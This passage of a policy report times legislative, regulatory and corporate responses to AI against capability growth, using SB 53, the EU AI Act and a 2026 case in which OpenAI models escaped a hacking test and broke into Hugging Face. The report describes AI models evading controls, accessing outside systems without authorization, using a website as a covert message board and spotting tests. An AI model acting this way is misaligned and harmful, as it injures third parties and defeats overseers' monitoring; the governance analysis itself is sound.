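# How long institutions take to respond to AI, compared with how fast AI capability changes

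## What is being compared and why

Societies respond to new technology through institutions. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies write rules, standards bodies publish technical specifications, courts decide cases and diplomats negotiate treaties. AI developers keep releasing more capable systems in the meantime, so by the time a rule takes effect, AI may differ a good deal from what the rule's drafters had in mind. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, "while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

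Training-compute thresholds are an example of a rule that AI has begun to outpace. Some governance regimes use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide whether it carries extra duties. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. The rule stays in force, but training compute has become a worse guide to what the rule's writers were worried about.

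The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reached much the same view, that AI development is outpacing "prior expert assessments and regulatory cycles". The two statements are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. But the remark about expert assessments has some direct support. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to publish an interim update to the first Safety Report because one report a year could not capture the changes. A yearly cycle was too slow even though they did not have to persuade a parliament or worry about lawsuits.

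### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem, and they were writing about it before AI became the main example. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". As early as 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned that technological change had begun to outrun the legal structure around it.

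*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) did much to popularize the term "pacing problem". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert claimed that science and technology had sped up while legal and ethical oversight had "become bogged down and slower", which is a stronger claim than people usually mean by the term. If they were right, the gap would widen even if technology advanced at a steady pace.

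Marchant explained separately why legislatures, agencies and courts are slow. Legislatures are often gridlocked and can take up only a fraction of the possible issues in a session. Headlines and disasters strongly influence which ones they take up, and after acting on a subject they may not return to it for a very long time. Rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies must produce more and more analysis to satisfy statutes and survive court challenges, so new rules come late and old ones go unrevised. Courts are slow partly by design, because following precedent keeps the law predictable, and also because a single case may have to go through several levels of appeal.

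As a result, Marchant said, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. The Delaney Clause, a food law, is an example of an outdated rule. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later work suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the text, and Congress was slow to do so. As examples of technologies that developed without a comprehensive framework, Marchant pointed to assisted reproduction and genetic testing.

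Marchant had numbers for technological change, such as transistor counts and the cost of DNA sequencing, but his evidence on law was mostly individual cases and expert opinion. He acknowledged that researchers disagree about how far rulemaking has ossified and why. His argument makes it plausible that law lags behind technology, but it doesn't show how to estimate the lag for a particular institution or tell whether a particular rule would come in time.

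One objection to this comparison is that it treats the pace of technology as fixed. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that such discussions have an air of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology advances by its own logic and society can only adjust. The objection has some force for AI, because a small number of companies train the leading models and choose how much to spend and when to release. Governments could try to change the technology's pace as well as their own. Marchant thought history made this very unlikely to work for technologies with great economic or military value. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to try anyway, by banning superintelligence before another warning shot. Because the pace of AI may change,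 it needs to be measured over a stated period.

Research on AI safety also lags behind AI capabilities, according to participants quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that capabilities were growing exponentially or faster while progress in controlling the systems was "linear at best, if not constant". This is one researcher's impression, and he offered no measurement to support it. If it is even roughly correct, a legislature could act quickly and still have no reliable technical remedy to require.

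### Why lateness matters more for catastrophic risk

For most harms, a late rule is still useful. A food safety law that comes too late for people who are already ill still protects everyone who eats afterwards. A rule that comes after a catastrophe may not offer that later protection. The cases that worry researchers most include AI helping someone build a biological weapon, and AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

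In such cases a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it soon enough. Two terms make this precise. The *available window* is the time between a usable warning and the point after which a response no longer helps. *Response latency* is the time from a stated starting event, such as that warning, to a response that has effect. With both clocks starting at the same warning, the response is in time only if

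response latency < available window.

A delay that is harmless for one risk can be too long for another, because the window for effective action differs. For example, developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall these models afterwards and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Any measure that relies on restricting who can obtain such a model therefore has to take effect before the release. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can still restrict or withdraw access later, so the window stays open longer.

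A window can also open late because nobody has a usable warning. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. Developers also hold much of the evidence. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share.

Officials therefore face what both the UN panel and the Safety Report call an evidence dilemma. They may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act on limited evidence, but good evidence may come too late to use. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." He argued that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if countries put off agreeing on common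 rules.

How urgent that advice is depends on how long the window is, and people disagree widely about that. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in much less time than major legislation normally takes. One person's judgement, reported second hand, cannot establish the length of the window. If Christiano is right, though, a statute started from scratch today and passed at the usual speed would come too late to protect against that risk, however well written.

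### The institutions and the models

Six kinds of institution come into the comparison.

- A legislature makes statutes. In the United States both houses of Congress must pass the same text, which normally then needs the president's signature. In the European Union the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on it.
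- An agency writes detailed rules under powers that a statute gives it. The ordinary US procedure is notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and then issues the final rule.
- A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), brings experts together to agree on technical specifications. Companies can usually choose whether to follow them, unless a law or a contract says otherwise.
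- A court applies existing law to a dispute. It generally has to wait until somebody brings a case.
- A treaty conference is a meeting of governments to negotiate an international agreement, which as a rule binds only the states that go on to accept it.
- An executive is a president, prime minister or cabinet. It can issue orders under powers it already has, sometimes with little or no consultation.

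Most of what these institutions produce is a *deliberative response*, a measure reached through consultation, debate or review rather than an order from one official or company. Much of the delay comes from steps that let affected people be heard and opponents point out mistakes. An executive order can skip many of these steps, and so can a company that decides to hold back a model. The UN panel observes that private firms often make the decisions about safeguards and release thresholds.

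The other side of the comparison is *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing data and answering scientific questions. A model can be at the frontier when a legislator begins drafting a law and well behind it when the law takes effect, so a law that names particular models or fixed technical features will become outdated as the frontier moves.

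### Three questions that people run together

"Regulation cannot keep up with AI" can mean at least three things: that institutions respond slowly, that AI changes quickly, or that rules do not work even once they are in force. The first can be checked against a list of dated events. The second requires a measure of capability, such as the length of task that a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

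*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study, a survey that questions experts over several rounds, on the future of European AI policy. One expert pointed out that the EU's AI Act took multiple years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. Both can be true, because the drafters had to commit themselves before they knew what the technology would become. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is young, society can steer it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change.

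Some critics think speed is the wrong goal. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, breakthroughs have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws entrench incumbents, suppress experimentation and replace long-standing legal principles with brittle special rules. Marchant conceded part of this in 2011. He thought it too early to regulate nanotechnology and cited the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which judges and juries had to rule on safety before scientists had adequate data. These are good reasons to doubt that a fast response is a good one, but they do not show that a slow response will arrive in time. Relying on established legal principles also causes delay, since a court has to wait for a case.

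The number of existing rules is a poor measure of whether they are adequate. UN News (2026) reports that there are more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide, and that people rarely test whether they work. A timing study that counted each one as a successful response would make institutions look faster than they are.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes separate measures for how long reporting takes, how long institutions take to respond, and how long it takes to adjust the way gains and losses are shared. The paper deals with AI that controls robots and other machines, and it leaves the measuring to future pilot projects.

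Whether a response to AI would come in time has to be worked out for each case. The first step is to define the events that start and stop the clock, and to divide the time between them into detection, decision, enactment and enforcement. Dated cases then show how long each kind of institution takes, including when it uses a faster legal route or emergency powers. Separate measurements show how much frontier models change over the same period. The last step is to estimate how much time is available to respond to the risk and compare it with how long the response would take, including the uncertainty in both. This comparison does not measure whether the response would be effective.

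## Dividing a response into stages and choosing its start and end

Dividing a response into four stages shows how long each part took. Two responses can each take two years for different reasons. In one case, nobody tells the government about the problem for eighteen months. In the other, the government hears within a week and spends the rest of the time arguing over a bill. A law that makes companies report incidents would shorten the first response but do little to shorten the second.

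- **Detection** starts with whatever event starts the clock, such as an accident or the release of a model. It ends when an institution that could act has a credible report of the problem.
- **Decision** starts with that report and ends when the institution formally commits itself to a measure, for instance by introducing a bill or publishing a proposed rule.
- **Enactment** starts with the formal proposal and ends when the institution adopts a binding text.
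- **Enforcement** starts with adoption and ends when the duties apply and an authority can make companies comply.

Response latency is t₄ − t₀, where t₀ is the date of the start event and t₄ is the date on which enforcement ends. The date of the first penalty is worth recording separately, but it is a poor end point because a law that everyone obeys may never lead to a penalty.

### Lags in economic policy

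Economists divided delays in this way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In his 1948 article *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman split a government's response to an economic disturbance into three lags. The first ends when officials recognize that they need to act, the second when they act, and the third when the action has its effects.

Friedman asked whether officials should adjust taxes and spending by judgement or let them adjust automatically, as happens when tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise in a recession. He argued that automatic reactions were faster because nobody has to recognize the recession first. For deliberate action, the second lag depended on the tool. A central bank could buy or sell securities very quickly. A tax change took considerably longer, even if officials had settled the details in advance, because they still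 had to print the forms and tell taxpayers.

Friedman also suspected that the policy tools that could be used soonest took the longest to work. Government purchases employ people almost at once, while a change in the money supply affects them indirectly. He called much of this conjecture and said there was no trustworthy evidence on how long the third lag lasts. The possible trade-off is still a good reason to time the whole response, because an official can sign an AI order in a day and then wait a long time for companies to change what they do.

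Friedman thought a late response could also do harm. If stimulus arrived after the economy had recovered, it would make economic swings larger. A late AI rule could do similar harm if it imposed costs to deal with a problem that had since changed.

Detection corresponds to Friedman's first lag. Decision and enactment together make up the second. It helps to separate them for legislatures, which may take years to agree that they want a law and more years to pass it. Enforcement covers only the beginning of the third, because harm may take a while to fall after companies start to comply.

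*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* also divides the time into three lags, but at different points. Observational lag lasts until robot deployment and its effects on workers' tasks are reliably visible, so it is similar to detection. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a "substantive" response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the affected workers or regions. The four stages have no equivalent of distributive lag, which is sensible to measure for job losses but much less so for a catastrophe.

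The paper counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, which ends the latency period, but does not count public statements or preliminary consultations. Under the four-stage scheme, a review is part of the decision stage, so the latency period continues after it opens. The same events can therefore have a much shorter latency under the paper's definition, and anyone comparing figures from different studies needs to check where each one stops measuring.

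The paper also warns that the lags need not occur in order, and that officials can look fast because they respond promptly to every deployment that companies report and never hear about the rest.

### What takes the time in each stage

**Detection.** Reporting deadlines strongly influence when governments find out about an incident. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets two in the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets four, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

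| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
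| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

All six deadlines start when the company learns of the problem. Under SB 53, this is when the developer discovers the incident (or, for the 24-hour deadline, the imminent risk), and under the EU code it is when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The EU code then requires the company to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

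Summaries of these rules can misstate when a deadline starts. An analysis for the California Assembly says the main SB 53 deadline is 15 days from the incident, but the law counts from discovery. If a developer takes three months to notice an incident, the state may not hear about it until three and a half months after it happened, even if everyone follows the law.

The EU deadlines have a different weakness, in that companies choose whether to sign the code. Article 55 of the AI Act does require providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance reposted by an Italian banking-law site, covers only Article 73, so its deadlines are not the ones for frontier models. The law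 firm Latham & Watkins adds that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

A reporting deadline also doesn't help when an incident falls outside the law's definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in the summer of 2026, a state official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In such cases the law doesn't speed up detection, and the government has to wait for the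 company or the victim to disclose the incident.

Different parts of a government can also find out at different times. Developers send SB 53 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office may forward a report to legislators, but it only has to give them an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) includes how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

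**Decision.** An institution that knows about a problem still has to take it up. Crowded legislative agendas, which Marchant discusses, can delay this stage, and so can vetoes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to undergo annual outside audits and maintain a kill switch. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in late September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

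A veto sends the response back to the decision stage. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". This rough guess is longer than the year between the veto and the signing of SB 53, presumably because SB 53 left out the audits.

Procedure takes up most of the enactment stage. According to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate 141 days later, passed the Assembly after another 107 days, and became law 17 days after that, on 29 September. Legislatures keep good records of these steps, so enactment is the easiest stage to time, and people are tempted to time only this stage.

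**Enforcement.** Legislators often give companies a grace period. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or recalling a model, until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Other delays are not written into any law. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need enough staff to make sense of the reports they receive, and powers to investigate when a brief summary leaves out important information.

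They also need evidence of a breach, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether anyone is looking for it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputed the allegation. The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

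### Where to start and stop the clock

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 3.3 years later. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 instead gives 1.67 years.

Both figures are correct. The first is the time the EU took to turn a proposal into law, and the second is the time from ChatGPT's release to the entry into force of a law that covers such systems. But the second is a poor guide to how long the EU would need for a new problem, because the Commission's draft was already 19 months old when ChatGPT came out. Anyone who uses 1.67 years to predict a future response is assuming that a suitable bill will already have been drafted when the problem appears.

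When a response begins before the event from which it is timed, its first stages have negative durations. Friedman allowed for this possibility, since officials with accurate forecasts could act before the need arose. Negative durations are informative and should stay in the record. Any for the AI Act need a qualification, though, because negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models after the original proposal.

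The measured response time depends just as much on the end date. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 2.67 years after ChatGPT's launch, and the Commission could enforce them after 3.67 years. Some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

The response time for SB 53 varies similarly with the starting point, so someone who wants to praise or criticize California can choose the figure that suits them. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that turned the bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The governor signed the bill 82 days after that announcement, 265 days after its introduction, and about a year after the veto of SB 1047.

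The best protection is to choose the start event before looking at the results and to use the same kind of event for every institution compared. When response time is compared with the available window, that event is the usable warning.

### Common measurement errors

The most serious error is to count only finished responses. Suppose an analyst follows five proposed rules. Two take effect, after 8 and 20 months. The other three are still pending when the analyst last checks, at 12, 24 and 30 months. The average for the finished rules is 14 months, but two of the pending rules have already taken longer than that.

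Statisticians call the pending cases right-censored because the analyst knows only that each takes longer than the time observed so far. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, uses this partial information. Each time a case finishes, the analyst calculates what share of the cases still under observation remain unfinished, and multiplies these shares together. At 8 months four of the five rules remain, which gives 0.8. At 20 months one of the three rules still under observation finishes, which gives 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. An estimated 53% of such rules would therefore still be unfinished after 20 months, so the estimated median is longer than 20 months. With five cases this estimate is very imprecise, and it assumes that the rules the analyst stopped watching were no faster or slower than the others. Failed proposals, such as vetoed bills, are no longer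 pending, so a study should report their share of all proposals alongside the timing of the rest.

Averages can also mislead when a few cases run for decades. If five responses take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 32 years, the mean is 8 years and the median is 2. The median describes a typical case better, but it doesn't show that a very long delay is possible. If institutions have four years to respond to a risk, the most useful figure is the share of cases that finished within that time, which here is four out of five.

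Some measurements of response time end when a law is signed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the dates on which SB 53 was proposed and signed, which are 265 days apart. According to CalMatters (2025), the duties and the fines of up to $1 million per violation started on 1 January 2026, so counting to that date adds 94 days.

Adding up the lengths of overlapping stages makes institutions look slower than they are. For example, experts drafted the EU code of practice during the year between the AI Act's entry into force and the date when its duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so adding the drafting time to that year would count the same months twice. Recording the date of each step and subtracting the first date from the last avoids this problem.

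### A recording template

A short record with the same entries for every case makes these errors easier to spot. It should include which companies the measure covers, since that can be a very small number. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 in late January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. For SB 53 the record might look like this:

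| Entry | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Start event | Veto of SB 1047, late September 2024 |
| Detection | Before the start event, as the legislature had already passed a bill on the problem |
| Decision | Ends 7 January 2025, when Wiener introduces SB 53 (major amendments on 9 July) |
| Enactment | Ends 29 September 2025, when the bill becomes law |
| Enforcement | Ends 1 January 2026, when the duties and fines begin to apply |
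| Binding duties | Report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish how they manage catastrophic risk |
| Companies covered | xAI and OpenAI in January 2026, from public information |
| Unfinished | First annual summary of incidents, due from 1 January 2027; evidence of compliance |

Critics can reply that how long a law took means little unless the law is adequate, and researchers have no agreed test of adequate AI regulation. Bank regulators are closer to having such a test, because international rules set the capital a bank must hold as ratios that an auditor can check. Governments want different things from AI law, so they may not agree on a common test for a long time.

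An analyst can still report how long a response took to have a specific legal effect. California put a duty to report critical safety incidents into force about 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, and people can accept that figure without agreeing that the duty is enough. For someone who regards annual outside audits as the minimum, California's response was still unfinished in September 2026, so its latency was at least two years. An analyst should give both figures and state the standard behind each.

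## Worked example: responses to the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party on their own from start to finish. The paper told policymakers to treat it as "a clear warning shot", a phrase OpenAI later used too. Both companies published dated accounts, which makes the responses unusually easy to time.

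The clock in this table starts on 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Company action | The incident |
| 10 | 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it | Company action | The incident |
| 38 | 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause | Company action | The incident, and probably the strength of its next model |
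| 46 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its review | Company action | The incident |
| 46 | 26 August | EU confirms its first information requests | Inquiry | New legal powers; the summer's incidents in part |
| By 46 | By 26 August | Anthropic discloses similar break-ins | Company action | Its own incident |
| 80 | 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitment | A run of safety failures and the September warnings |
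| 95 | 14 October | Press reports an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Both companies' incidents |
| 146 | 4 December | Press reports that the EU plans formal proceedings | Inquiry, not yet open | Both companies' incidents |

None of these is a new rule that AI companies have to follow. The EU's requests come closest, because companies must answer them, but a company can answer without changing how it tests its models.

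### What the companies did

Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on day 5, the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own AI on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day.

OpenAI took eight days to detect the incident. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the test runs the same day. It could move quickly because the runs were on its own computers and it needed nobody else's agreement. But Covino and colleagues date the attack to 11–13 July, so OpenAI acted about six days too late to protect Hugging Face. Stopping the runs was still useful because the models were by then active inside OpenAI's own research network.

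The response time is longer if it is counted from late May. OpenAI's review dates the models' first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance. If what the team saw counts as a usable warning, OpenAI had about six weeks to prevent the break-in but did not use them because the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

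OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The detection time, measured from 11 July, would then have been negative. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation.

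OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a *pre-authorised trigger*, a rule adopted in advance that takes effect when a stated event occurs. It shortens the decision stage because nobody has to debate each time whether to stop, but it only works if the monitors detect the problem.

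The company's other responses took longer. By 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model that was mainly responsible and cut off researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI's (2026) updates to its first disclosure. OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

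OpenAI lists the training delays among its responses to the incident. But it attributes its new safeguards to the incident "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model", so it might have taken some of these precautions without the incident. On the day of the review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved, which gave the public an account besides OpenAI's.

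Anthropic made a similar disclosure during the summer. One of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Another incident took more than three months to become public, compared with ten days for Hugging Face. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Timing only the Hugging Face incident would therefore make detection seem faster than it often is.

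### How the EU came to ask questions

The European Commission could demand answers only because the EU had adopted the AI Act two years earlier. The Act set the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models to begin on 2 August 2026, day 22. The Commission says that during the previous year its AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them. If the break-in had happened in the summer of 2025, the Commission would have had to rely on that kind of cooperation for about a year.

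Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

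Reports differ on how many companies received the EU's information requests. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the safety requests went to selected developers, while copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. It also notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

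The July incident probably influenced the August requests, but it is hard to say how much. The copyright questions were unrelated to it, and a regulator with new powers would probably have used them soon even without the incident. But the question about AI systems stealing models fits the summer's events. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so OpenAI may not have been among them.

The link is clearer for the requests that came to light in the autumn. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, Constantin writes, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the office wanted more detail on the breaches,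 including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. Using 14 October as the date of the EU's first formal step would overstate its delay by 49 days.

Five days before that report, the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission also lists how well people can monitor models and AI systems that improve themselves as subjects of the meeting.

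According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Of the four stages, detection was complete by day 10 at the latest, since OpenAI's disclosure was public, and the EU had finished enactment in 2024. The decision to open proceedings was still pending on day 146, so an analyst can record only that the EU's latency exceeds 146 days.

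After proceedings open, several steps remain before a fine. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August. The rules let the company see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings. These steps protect the company from a mistaken decision, but they also delay the final decision.

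### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the July incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks it probably does, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what Küsters calls the most consequential AI security incident so far.

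The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, takes the opposite view. It argues that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's later review only partly weakens this argument. The review found that an internal model the company never meant to release drove the main intrusion, but that Sol agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

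The Act covers at least Sol's part in the incident if a model loses the exemption once it is on sale, but covers none of the incident if every internal test counts as research. An incident that involved only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act on either reading. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

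The Commission may not need to rely on the reporting duty. Stanciuc mentions that it could instead treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a company disagreed and went to court, the response would take even longer.

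The Act also does not make clear how severe an incident must be to count as serious under the reporting duty. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but did not formally report the RubyGems incident or another in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. If so, the AI Office has to learn of less severe incidents from someone else, even though they might be the earliest warnings.

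### What Washington did

Covino and colleagues found no US federal duty to report incidents involving internal models, and they thought the July 2026 incident probably fell below the state reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The same day, Trump signed an executive order that does bind federal agencies, but it told them to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

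The accord got its first deadlines more than two months later, on 3 December. The White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (day 173), and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (day 204), as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the companies meet the first deadline, the accord will begin to have a practical effect about three months after they signed it. Its enforcement stage would still be incomplete, because no authority could force a company to keep to the accord.

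Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures, so it would be misleading to describe it simply as an 80-day response to the Hugging Face incident. In mid-September, industry leaders issued grim warnings about AI, current and former employees spoke out, and the heads of several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety work. The accord came about two weeks after those warnings. The July incident contributed to the accord, but there is no way to tell whether it would have produced one by itself.

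Congress also reacted mainly to the September warnings. On 16 September, day 67, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a new urgency among some members, the same week most members left Washington until after the November election. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the companies to regulate themselves, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately".

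The members had earlier work to build on. A bipartisan House task force had published a report in 2024, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a comprehensive proposal earlier in 2026. But leaders of both parties had shown little interest. Republicans disagreed among themselves about what to do, and Democrats appeared willing to wait for the majority they expected to win. The members also had to settle whether a federal law should override state AI laws, a question that Representative Kat Cammack had said in March would be among the hardest.

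The Democrats won both houses of Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and they take control in January 2027. If they then pass a law, its latency will include several months when a proposal was ready but the parties had political reasons not to act on it.

### How far one case can be generalized

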